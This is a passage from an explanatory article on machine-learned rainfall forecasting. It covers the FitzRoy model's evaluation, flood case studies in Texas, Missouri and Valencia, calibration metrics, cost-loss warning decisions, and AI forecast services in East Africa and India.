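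The first learned systems for this range trained mainly on radar. Baggio and Muzy credit DeepMind's DGMR (2021) with highly realistic rain maps and probabilities for the next 90 minutes. They credit Google's MetNet and MetNet-2 with skilful forecasts up to 12 hours ahead on a 1 km grid. NowcastNet (2023) concentrated on extreme rain. But Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, find that forecasts from such systems often become unrealistically smooth as lead time increases. A radar image shows current storms but contains little information about those that will form later. When the location of the rain is uncertain, a score that judges each point separately favours forecasts that spread it out.

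Newer systems produce several distinct forecasts instead. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) has four members, runs to six hours and reports scores for rain of 32 and 64 mm an hour, heavy enough to cause flash floods. However, four members can give only five different probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 20%, there is a 41% chance that none of the four predicts it.

### How FitzRoy makes a forecast

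Sener and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, published FitzRoy on 30 October 2026. The system forecasts rain over the contiguous United States for each of the next 24 hours. In live use, it takes in recent radar estimates, output from NOAA's global physics-based model and the NBM's rain forecasts. A network condenses these into an internal description of the atmosphere and advances it hour by hour. Two separate parts then turn each hour's description into a forecast.

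The probability part estimates hourly rainfall at any chosen point. It divides rainfall into 400 classes of 0.25 mm, plus a final class for 100 mm or more, and gives each class a probability. Adding the probabilities of the classes above a threshold gives the probability of exceeding it. The developers trained this part on observations at separate points, so it doesn't have to produce a realistic storm.

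The other part draws rain maps, in three stages of training:

1. A network learns to compress rain maps into a grid of codes from a vocabulary of 16,384. Each code stands for a pattern of rain about 32 km across.
2. A diffusion model learns to fill in a hidden grid of codes, given the state of the atmosphere. GenCast removes noise from numbers, whereas this model starts with every code hidden and reveals them over 32 steps.
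3. Reinforcement learning tunes the diffusion model. It draws ten maps for the same hour, compares them with the observed rain, and becomes more likely to draw maps like the best ones.

The reward in the third stage is mostly the fractions skill score over neighbourhoods 25 km across, so a forecast that slightly misplaces a storm still gets credit. A smaller part, 10% for hourly totals, depends on frequency bias, the number of times the model forecasts an amount divided by the number of times it occurs. The reward uses thresholds of 0.25, 2, 8 and 16 mm, but the 16 mm threshold has a weight of zero for hourly totals. Sener and colleagues found that tuning improved the forecasts more than any other component they tested, including at thresholds outside the reward, and that the gains were largest for heavier rain.

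Tuning for skill can make a set of maps overconfident. Suppose a storm has a 60% chance of hitting valley A and a 40% chance of hitting valley B. A model that draws the storm over A in 60% of its maps will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always draws it over A will be right 60% of the time. A reward for accurate maps therefore favours the second model, even though an ensemble of its maps would give A a 100% chance. The frequency term doesn't prevent this, because both models draw one storm each time. Sener and colleagues limit the effect by penalising the tuned model for moving far from the original one, but they also reduce the randomness further to produce their single published map. Forecasters who want a probability should therefore take it from the probability part.

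That part covers one hour at a time, and FitzRoy generates each hour's map separately, so neither part directly gives the probability of a rainfall total over several hours. Hamill's hourly probabilities had the same limitation, and he needed a second network to estimate the probabilities of multi-hour totals.

### The test against radar and gauges

Sener and colleagues trained FitzRoy on data up to June 2024 and reserved the period from August 2024 onward for testing. The main scores come from 224 runs, four a day for two weeks each in October 2024 and in January, April and July 2025. They compared the forecasts with radar rainfall estimates on a 1 km grid, which FitzRoy also trained on, and with rain gauge readings, which were not a training target.

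| Rival | Type | FitzRoy's margin |
|---|---|---|
| HRRR | Physics-based, single forecast | Large on most measures |
| Control member of ECMWF's ensemble | Physics-based, single forecast | Large on most measures |
| NBM | Statistical blend | Large on most measures |
| AIFS Single, GraphCast and GenCast | Learned, global | Better on every measure, for 6- or 12-hour totals |
| StormCast | Learned, 3 km grid | Level or better, for rain rates over part of the country |
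| HREF | Physics-based ensemble | Modest, with some differences not significant |

The narrow margin over HREF is the most informative result, because HREF was the strongest physics-based rival and the only fine-grid ensemble in the test. The comparison with HREF looks fair. Its combined output isn't archived, so Sener and colleagues rebuilt it from the members, using the methods that gave it the best scores. The global models were at a disadvantage, because a forecast on a 25 km grid can't match peaks on a 1 km grid. GraphCast and GenCast had one advantage, because they started from ERA5, which isn't available in time for a live forecast.

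FitzRoy uses the output of physics-based models, so it is not a purely learned alternative to them. When the developers retrained it without the NBM, it still beat ECMWF's control on every measure, matched or beat the HRRR, and beat the NBM on nearly all measures. But the NBM was the second-largest source of skill after reinforcement learning, especially for heavy rain, so FitzRoy's lead over HREF may depend on the NBM.

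FitzRoy is also faster than HREF, an advantage that the main scores leave out. It needs about 20 seconds on one graphics processor to produce the map for one hour, whereas at 04:00 UTC the newest HREF run is four hours old. FitzRoy's lead over HREF grew when Sener and colleagues allowed for such delays. However, HREF ended four days after the paper's date, and the paper does not compare FitzRoy with REFS.

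### Calibration of FitzRoy's probabilities

Sener and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for four thresholds from 0.25 to 16 mm an hour. FitzRoy's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies at all four, with no systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. Separate diagrams are better evidence than a single average, which could hide faults at the higher thresholds. FitzRoy's rain maps also contained each amount about as often as it occurred, apart from slightly too much heavy rain. The NBM and ECMWF's control had far too little heavy rain.

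These results don't extend to the amounts that cause the worst floods. The 170 mm that fell on Hunt in three hours averages 57 mm an hour, about three and a half times the highest threshold tested. The Australian forecasting company Weatherzone describes the three-hour rainfall in the area as a 1-in-1,000-year event. The diagrams also include any group of probabilities with at least 1,000 samples. On a 1 km grid, one storm 36 km across can produce that many in an hour, so some of the points for heavy rain may come from very few storms.

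### The Texas Hill Country flood of July 2025

In the early hours of 4 July, clusters of thunderstorms kept forming over the same part of the Hill Country and dropped more than 300 mm of rain. Sener and colleagues compared forecasts of the average rain between 03 and 09 UTC in a box of about 44 by 39 km around Camp Mystic, a summer camp near Hunt. FitzRoy predicted extreme rain there 19 hours ahead and kept doing so in later runs, with totals slightly too high. The HRRR predicted far too little rain even six hours ahead, and its forecasts became worse as the flood approached. The HREF run that started at 18 UTC on 3 July showed a possibility of very heavy rain in central Texas, but in the wrong place and over too small an area.

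Sener and colleagues conclude that existing models largely missed the record-breaking totals. The Eyewall's *Making sense of the weather that led to a horrible Texas flooding* (2025) and the Daily Herald's *Some weather models predicted the Texas floods*, a Washington Post report, cover the same forecasts but qualify this conclusion. They focus on the heaviest totals that the models gave anywhere in the region.

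| Forecast issued (local time) | Source | Heaviest rain forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday night, 2 July | HRRR | 7–9 inches (180–230 mm) in a few spots |
| Thursday morning, 3 July | HRRR | 10–13 inches (250–330 mm) |
| Thursday morning | HREF | 10 inches (250 mm) or more in spots |
| Thursday afternoon | NAM nest | More than 12 inches (300 mm), in roughly the right area |
| Thursday afternoon and evening | National Weather Service | 5–7 inches (130–180 mm) in isolated places |
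| Thursday evening | HRRR | Up to 20 inches (510 mm) |

Both accounts can be right, because the physics-based models forecast extreme amounts but mostly in the wrong place, which kept the average low for the box around Camp Mystic. Sener and colleagues note that the heaviest rain moved from run to run in HREF and the HRRR but stayed over the flooded area in FitzRoy. FitzRoy's advantage in this flood was therefore mainly in location and consistency. A neighbourhood probability for the whole Hill Country would have favoured the physics-based models more than the box average does.

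In its official outlook on 2 July, the Weather Prediction Center put the area at "slight risk", which means at least a 15% chance of flash flooding within 25 miles (40 km) of a point. The Eyewall said the next category up was probably justified. The flood doesn't prove the outlook was too low, since an event with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

Li (2026), in *Inunda*, tested ensemble probabilities at shorter range. The rain forecasts came from NOAA's Warn-on-Forecast System, an 18-member physics-based ensemble on a 1 km grid. Li ran a flood model once for each member and calculated the share of runs with water deeper than 10 cm in each cell. Nine sets of forecasts started at half-hour intervals, from 5.8 to 1.8 hours before the simulated flood peak.

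Five to six hours ahead, the members predicted far too small a rise in the river at Hunt and got the timing wrong. About two hours ahead, they nearly reached the peak that the flood model gives with radar rainfall. That peak was about 3.5 m below the observed one, partly because the model's 30 m grid is too coarse for the narrow river channel. Over the same period, the area with at least a 50% chance of flooding shrank from about 95 to 36 km². The earlier forecasts thus had high probabilities of shallow water over a wide area but too little water in the river. Since Li checked the forecasts only at the Hunt gauge, it isn't clear how many of those high probabilities were wrong.

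### The Missouri flood of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, a nearly stationary band of storms dropped more than 200 mm of rain on south-east Missouri in less than 12 hours. Sener and colleagues averaged the rain from 03 to 12 UTC over a box of about 80 by 80 km. This box has almost four times the area of the Texas box, so misplaced storms affect the average less. FitzRoy again gave a signal of extreme rain 18 to 20 hours ahead. It forecast a narrow band of about the right intensity and shape, with some error in its position, and later runs gave similar forecasts. The physics-based models forecast too little rain, put the band in the wrong place, or both.

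This flood is the better test of whether FitzRoy works on new weather, because it happened two years after the training data ended. It also fell outside the eight test weeks, whereas the Texas flood fell within them and so counts towards the average scores as well as being a case study.

### Why two floods can't establish calibration

The developers chose both floods after they happened, so these cases don't show how often the system gives false alarms. A system that forecast 300 mm somewhere in Texas every week would also have predicted the first flood. Even if two such forecasts had been picked at random and both had come true, the 95% confidence interval for how often they come true would be 16% to 100%.

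The results also depend on the choice of cases. Sener and colleagues examine seven events, all with damaging weather, and FitzRoy did better in some than in others. Like the other models, it had difficulty with the details of the August 2024 floods in Connecticut and New York, though it showed large totals on Long Island 9 to 12 hours ahead. The seven events don't include the Texas Hill Country floods of mid-July 2026, which came less than a week after the Missouri flood. The University of Maryland's *Multi-Day Flash Flooding Event Strikes Texas Hill Country* (2026) counts nine flash flood emergencies in those floods and notes that the Weather Prediction Center had flagged heavy rain up to five days ahead. Comparing FitzRoy's forecasts for that week with the official ones would be an obvious next test.

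Forecasters already face the false-alarm problem with fine-grid models. Matt Lanza, who writes for The Eyewall, told the Post that it is hard to know whether models are "going ballistic for no reason" or indicating something significant. To check this for FitzRoy, a verifier would define an event in advance, such as an average of 100 mm of rain in six hours over any 40 by 40 km box, and count every forecast of it. The table shows two invented systems during a period with ten such events.

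| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the event | 40 | 10 |
| Floods caught | 8 | 4 |
| Floods missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 32 | 6 |
| Share of forecasts that came true | 20% | 40% |
| Critical success index | 0.19 | 0.25 |

In the full count, four out of five of system A's forecasts were false alarms, but case studies of the ten floods would make the system look twice as good. A flood manager who knows the false alarm rate may still accept it. To test calibration, the verifier would also draw a reliability diagram for the same event.

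Such a count is feasible for FitzRoy. Four runs a day for two years, with 24 hourly maps in each, would take about 390 hours on one graphics processor, or 16 days. Cases of the most extreme amounts would still be scarce, but the test would cover about 13 times as many days as the eight weeks.

### When the usual calibration error looks fine

A network can also be badly calibrated at the rainfall amounts that matter while its overall calibration score looks good. *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* (Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko, 2025) traces this to the expected calibration error, the usual measure for networks that choose between classes. This measure uses only the class to which the network gives the highest probability, and compares that probability with how often the class is correct.

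Suppose a network gives the same forecast for 100 grid cells:

| Rain in the hour | Forecast probability | Observed share of cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| Up to 5 mm | 50% | 50% |
| More than 5 mm | 40% | 20% |

The most likely class, "up to 5 mm", has a forecast probability of 50% and occurs in 50% of the cells, so the expected calibration error is zero. But the forecast gives a 40% chance of more than 5 mm when it should be 20%, and a 90% chance of any rain when it should be 70%.

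Kurki and colleagues, who work at the Finnish instrument maker Vaisala, propose the expected thresholded calibration error (ETCE). It replaces the classes with exceedance probabilities:

ETCE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (1/B) |observed frequency(b, R_k) − mean forecast probability(b, R_k)|

R_k is one of K rainfall thresholds, and b is one of B groups of forecasts with similar probabilities. The result is the average distance from the diagonal across the reliability diagrams for all thresholds. Every group counts equally, because weighting groups by their number of forecasts would let dry cells dominate the average.

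They applied it to a network that forecasts rain rates up to four hours ahead in 12 classes, the highest for rates above 10 mm an hour. The uncorrected network was overconfident across lead times and thresholds, with an ETCE of 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. They then tried three corrections.

| Correction | ETCE | F1 score at 1 mm an hour (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.079 | 0.565 |
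| One softening factor for all forecasts | 0.080 | 0.565 |
| A separate softening factor for each point | 0.082 | 0.564 |
| Softening only the forecasts that look wrong | 0.060 | 0.564 |

The successful method, selective scaling, uses a small second network to identify forecasts whose most likely class is probably wrong, then lowers the confidence of only those forecasts. It cut the error by about 23% with almost no change in skill. Scaling every forecast by a single factor can't do this, because it also lowers confidence that is justified.

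The evidence has limits for extreme rain. Kurki and colleagues argue from the definition of the usual error that it misses these faults, but they don't report its value for their own network. The new measure uses absolute differences, so it gives little weight to large relative errors in forecasts of rare events. A forecast of 1% for something that happens 0.1% of the time is ten times too high but adds less than one percentage point to its group's error. The measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a verifier still needs the diagrams.

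The training method also affects a network's probabilities at high thresholds. Using data from south-eastern France for 2016 to 2018, Baggio and Muzy compared networks that learn only whether rain or wind passes a threshold with networks that learn the whole distribution and calculate the chance from it. The whole-distribution networks did better for rare events, including intense hourly rain. Three years contain about 26,000 hours, so a site exceeds its one-in-a-thousand hourly amount only about 26 times. A network trained on yes-or-no outcomes has just those cases to learn from, while a whole-distribution network also learns from ordinary rain how the distribution shifts with the weather. The exact shape of the distribution mattered less than getting its average and spread right.

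## Deciding when to warn

In the earlier check of a single forecast, the town had an 8% chance of more than 150 mm of rain. Its flood manager has to decide whether to put staff on call, set up barriers or move people out. An 8% chance may justify some of these steps but not others, depending on what each one costs and how much damage it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of protecting the town, L the loss that protection prevents if the flood comes, and p the chance of the flood. The average expense is

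with protection: C

without protection: p × L

Protection is cheaper on average when p × L > C, or p > C/L, where p is the chance of a flood, C is the cost of protection and L is the damage it would prevent. If barriers cost €50,000 to put up and prevent €1 million of damage, the cost-loss ratio C/L is 0.05, so using them is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 5%. Damage that the barriers can't prevent doesn't count towards L, because it is the same with or without them.

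Nath, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based rainfall forecasts for Early Warnings over the Greater Horn of Africa*, use this rule to turn rainfall probabilities into yes-or-no triggers. They measure how much a forecast helps a user by its relative economic value:

value = (E_fixed − E) / (E_fixed − E_perfect)

E is the expense of a user who follows the forecasts, which is C for every hit or false alarm and L for every miss. E_fixed is the expense of always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. E_perfect is the expense of protecting only when the event happens. A value of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than the cheaper fixed choice.

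The town's 100 days from the verification example show how the value depends on the user. The forecaster gave a 50% chance of more than 25 mm of rain on 10 days, and that much fell on three of them. On the other 90 days the forecaster gave a 2% chance, and that much fell on two. The table gives expenses over the 100 days as multiples of L.

| Cost-loss ratio | Days with protection | Following the forecasts | Best fixed habit | Perfect forecasts | Relative economic value |
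|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | The 10 days at 50% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | The 10 days at 50% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | The 10 days at 50% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | −0.33 |

The Brier skill score of these forecasts was only 0.06, yet they halve the expense of a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05. A user with a ratio of 0.4 would be better off ignoring them. That user protects on days when the forecast probability is 50%, but heavy rain falls on only 30% of those days, less than the 40% needed to justify the cost. With only five events in the sample, the exact values are very uncertain.

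### What a wrong probability costs

A miscalibrated probability costs the user money only when the forecast and the true chance lie on opposite sides of the user's ratio. The average extra expense is then L times the gap between the true chance and the ratio.

| Cost-loss ratio | Forecast | True chance | Decision | Expected expense | Expense of the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 8% | Don't protect | 0.08 L | 0.05 L |
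| 0.3 | 60% | 10% | Protect | 0.30 L | 0.10 L |
| 0.3 | 2% | 8% | Don't protect | 0.08 L | 0.08 L |

In the first row, the user takes no action and the expected expense is 60% higher than necessary. In the second, the user spends 0.3 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. The third row has the same bad forecast as the first, but the error does no harm because neither 2% nor 8% would justify protection at that ratio.

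An overconfident ensemble can cause both kinds of mistake. Underestimating low probabilities matters most for floods, because lives are at stake and the ratios are small. In the earlier bell-curve example, the ensemble's spread implied a 1 in 30,000 chance of more than 100 mm, while past errors implied 16%. Many people should act on a 16% chance, but almost none of them would if they were given the ensemble's figure.

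Users who know that a model's probabilities are biased can change the probability at which they act instead of waiting for a corrected forecast. If events forecast at 2% happen 8% of the time, a manager with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 should act on a 2% forecast. Finding out how often such events happen takes a long record of past forecasts from the same model.

A forecaster who sends only a "yes" or "no" in effect chooses one ratio for everybody. The 30% warning threshold in the Laxmi test on Indian storms, for example, suits users whose ratio is about 0.3. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a calibrated probability leads to better outcomes than a yes-or-no message made from it when users differ in ways the forecaster can't see. In the paper's example, there is a 30% chance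 that the first rains of the season will be a false start. A farmer who would lose everything if the crop failed may find planting too risky, while one with a second income may plant.

The cost-loss rule minimises the average expense, but a farmer who could not recover from a single loss may sensibly protect at a probability below C/L, even though this costs more in the long run.

### Why warnings at low probabilities are often right

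Protecting against extreme rain often costs little compared with the damage it prevents, so the cost-loss ratio is small and a warning is justified even at a low probability. Most warnings will then be false alarms, even if the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right.

Suppose that over 1,000 days a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of a flood on 20 days, 10% on 40 days and 0.1% on the rest. About 11 floods will occur. The table shows the average results for a manager with a ratio of 0.05.

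| Trigger | Warnings | Floods with a warning | Floods missed | False alarms | Expense (multiples of L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 5.9 |
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10.9 |

With the 10% trigger, five out of six warnings are false alarms. Raising the trigger to 30% removes 36 of these false alarms, but the town then misses four more floods and its costs rise by half. A better forecaster could reduce both false alarms and missed floods by distinguishing dangerous days from the others more sharply. The probabilities are already calibrated, so better calibration would not help.

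False alarms may also lead people to stop responding to warnings. Each warning then prevents less damage, so L is smaller and the right trigger is higher. This effect is hard to measure, and managers who overestimate it will warn too rarely.

Low triggers also need forecasts that distinguish between small probabilities. Counting members in a 50-member ensemble can't give a probability between 0 and 2%. ECMWF reports that its ecPoint forecasts of gauge totals are much better than the raw ensemble at separating days with more than 50 mm in 12 hours from other days. They are as good at this ten days ahead as the raw ensemble is one or two days ahead. Part of the gain probably comes from their finer steps between low probabilities.

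### Staged warnings

Flood managers can usually choose among several protective steps, each with its own cost-loss ratio. Putting staff on call might have a ratio of 0.01, closing riverside roads 0.05 and evacuating a district 0.3. As the storm approaches and the probability rises, the manager can take these steps in order. If the probability falls, the town has paid only for the cheap ones. The early steps also save time later, since a town can't evacuate at two hours' notice if nobody is on duty.

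The UK Met Office chooses between yellow, amber and red warnings by combining the likelihood of an event with its impact, so a yellow warning can mean a small chance of severe damage or a large chance of minor disruption. As in the cost-loss rule, the reasoning is based on expected loss, which is the probability times the damage. A 10% chance of €100 million in damage has a higher expected loss than a 60% chance of €5 million.

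Other services define their levels mainly by either probability or rainfall amount. In the United States, the "slight risk" level, which covered the Texas Hill Country before the July 2025 flood, starts at a 15% chance of flash flooding. Spain bases its colours on the amount of rain. In the warnings for Valencia in October 2024, yellow started at 20 mm in an hour or 60 mm in 12 hours, orange at 40 or 100 mm, and red at 90 or 180 mm.

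### Valencia, October 2024

Gascón and colleagues report that the Extreme Forecast Index was between 0.7 and 0.8 six days before the Valencia flood and close to 1 four days before. In the forecast issued on 26 October, three days ahead, the Shift of Tails passed 5 in Valencia province. Neither index is a probability, but a Shift of Tails this high means that at least a tenth of the ensemble members were far above the 99th percentile of the model's climate. The ensemble therefore gave at least a 10% chance of an exceptional rainfall total three days ahead, which was enough to justify cheap precautions.

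On 20 October, Spain's national weather service, AEMET, mentioned a possible storm system for 27–29 October. On 27 October it said that more than 150 mm of rain in 24 hours was likely in parts of the Valencia region and Murcia. AEMET's *Informe sobre el episodio meteorológico de precipitaciones torrenciales y persistentes* (2024) lists its warnings for the four zones of Valencia province on 29 October. The table gives the main ones in local time, along with the regional government's alert.

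| Time | Warning |
|---|---|
| 27 October, 11:33 | Yellow in all four zones |
| 27 October, 23:01 | Orange in both inland zones, for 100 mm in 12 hours |
| 28 October, 22:48 | Orange inland, now for 140 mm; coast still yellow |
| 29 October, 7:36 | Red on the southern coast until noon |
| 29 October, 9:41 | Red on the northern coast and in the northern inland zone until 18:00 |
| 29 October, 17:49 | Red on the northern coast extended to 20:00, and later to 22:00 |
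| 29 October, 20:11 | Regional government's alert to mobile phones |

The forecasts underestimated the rain and misplaced it. One day ahead, ECMWF's control run gave a maximum of 150–200 mm in 24 hours, and AEMET's regional model, with a 2.5 km grid, gave 175–250 mm. Between 500 and 800 mm fell on an area of about 15 by 15 km. The control run kept the rain too close to the coast, while the regional model put the peak too far inland. Spain's Real Academia de Ciencias says that torrential-rain situations can be forecast very reliably up to three days ahead, but that forecasting the storms themselves precisely is still technically difficult.

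These errors also affected the warnings. The southern inland zone stayed at orange all day. The red warnings were for 180–200 mm in 12 hours, and the gauge at Turís recorded 720 mm, but red is the highest level, so a better forecast of the amount would not have changed the colour. The warning zones also mark only where rain will fall, and many of the people in danger were downstream of it.

The response failed in a different way, because the phone alert went out more than twelve hours after the first red warning and more than ten hours after the second. Fernández, Calvo and colleagues (2025) also put the delay at 12 hours and conclude that the alert came too late. According to a log from Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024), AEMET's Valencia office phoned the region's civil protection service at 7:31 on 29 October to report the red warning for the southern coast. It called again five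 minutes later to correct an entry that had the wrong zone. AEMET's *Estudio sobre la situación de lluvias intensas, localmente torrenciales y persistentes* (2024) shows that a persistent line of storms was over inland parts of the province from 5:00 to 15:00.

Forecast uncertainty can't explain such a long delay, because the highest warning level was in force for most of the day. A phone alert costs very little compared with the lives it may save, so its cost-loss ratio is tiny. The call log is limited evidence because AEMET belongs to the ministry that published it, and the log doesn't show what the officials who received the calls understood.

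### Corrected ensembles in East Africa

The weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia run their own regional models out to seven days, but only as single forecasts, because they lack the computers for an ensemble. For three years, forecasters in the region have also used a system that corrects ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which a neural network takes the average and spread of ECMWF's forecasts of rain, cloud, wind and other variables and draws 1,000 possible rain maps on a grid of about 11 km. The developers trained it on IMERG satellite estimates, alongside a second network that learned to tell its maps from real ones. An ordinary desktop computer produces 1,000 maps for each of seven lead times in under half an hour.

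From June 2023 to June 2024, ECMWF's uncorrected forecasts of 24-hour rain had a worse CRPS than climatology, averaged over the region, at lead times beyond two to three days. For six-hour totals, they were worse within a day. The corrected forecasts stayed better than climatology out to seven days, but IMERG was both the training target and the reference, which favors the corrected forecasts. A simpler statistical method did about as well, but it gives only a probability for each place. Forecasters in Kenya and Ethiopia valued the individual maps, which show the kind of weather that could bring the rain.

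The system is weakest for heavy rain. The network underestimates how often more than about 80 mm of rain falls in a day, and by more than the raw ensemble does. When it gives extreme rain a low probability, that probability is therefore likely to be too low, which hurts users with small cost-loss ratios. Quantile mapping corrected the frequencies but made the CRPS worse.

The trigger method of Nath and colleagues deals with this by adding a second correction for one chosen event, such as more than 40 mm in a day. Once the probability of that event is calibrated, a user can compare it directly with C/L. *Predicting East Africa's rainfall extremes with calibrated, hybrid physical and AI systems* reports encouraging gains from this approach at higher rainfall thresholds. The project behind the service, SEWAA, publishes curves of relative economic value for different thresholds, lead times and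 cost-loss ratios, so a relief agency can look up whether the forecasts would help with its decision. The curves use 2021, 2023 and 2024 as test years. Cooper's team trained its network on 2018–2021, so if the curves come from the same version of the network, the 2021 results are not an independent test.

Machio (2026) reported in July, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Transform Climate Forecasting and Early Warning in Eastern Africa?*, that the national services were still testing the system beside their usual forecasts before full adoption. "Daily use" therefore doesn't yet mean that the system triggers warnings by itself.

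### Choosing scores from farmers' decisions

Indian farmers who plant at the first rains may lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so they need to know when the monsoon will really begin. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) built a test of weather models around the decision of when to plant. The method would also suit flood warnings, although they applied it to the onset of the monsoon rather than to extreme rain.

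The researchers defined the event as the start of the first five-day wet spell after 2 June that is typical of the local rainy season. They scored date errors, missed onsets and false alarms separately because a false start is a greater danger to a farmer without savings than a date that is a few days off. The forecasts started twice a week from early May every year, whether or not the onset was near, so each model had many chances to produce a false alarm.

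The team compared six learned models with ECMWF's physics-based model. In central India from 2019 to 2024, most models predicted the onset up to 15 days ahead, with errors about two days smaller than if they had used the historical average date. No model was best on every score. FuXi was competitive on most, but in some summers it never forecast an onset. Over 30 days, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier skill score than NeuralGCM but was worse at ranking likely onset periods above unlikely ones. A developer choosing by a single score could have picked a model that served farmers poorly in another way. The ensembles were generally overconfident, and six years were too few to rank the models firmly.

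The reference forecast should reflect the decision too. Aitken's team points out that farmers know whether the rains have already started. In one area at about 18°N, historical dates alone give a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If the monsoon hasn't arrived by then, the chance is

chance next week, given no onset yet = 9% / share of years with a later onset

which the team puts at 42%, so the onset came later than 26 June in about a fifth of years. A model that gave 30% would look skilful against 9%, but it would mislead a farmer who already expected 42%. For a flood, the equivalent reference would include what the manager already knows, such as that the river is high or the ground is saturated.

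The uncorrected NeuralGCM forecasts were not good enough to send out when measured against this stricter reference. Aitken and colleagues therefore used a regression to combine NeuralGCM and AIFS with the historical probabilities and calibrate the result. In tests on 2000–2024, the combined forecasts had a Brier score about 15% better than that of the stricter reference one week ahead, and a smaller advantage out to four weeks.

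India's agriculture ministry sent these probabilities to 38 million farmers in 2025. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks, and the forecasts captured the pause. Their Brier score was about 20% better than the historical dates' score, though those dates did unusually badly that year. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had already met the team's definition of onset before the first message went out, so farmers there got no advance notice.
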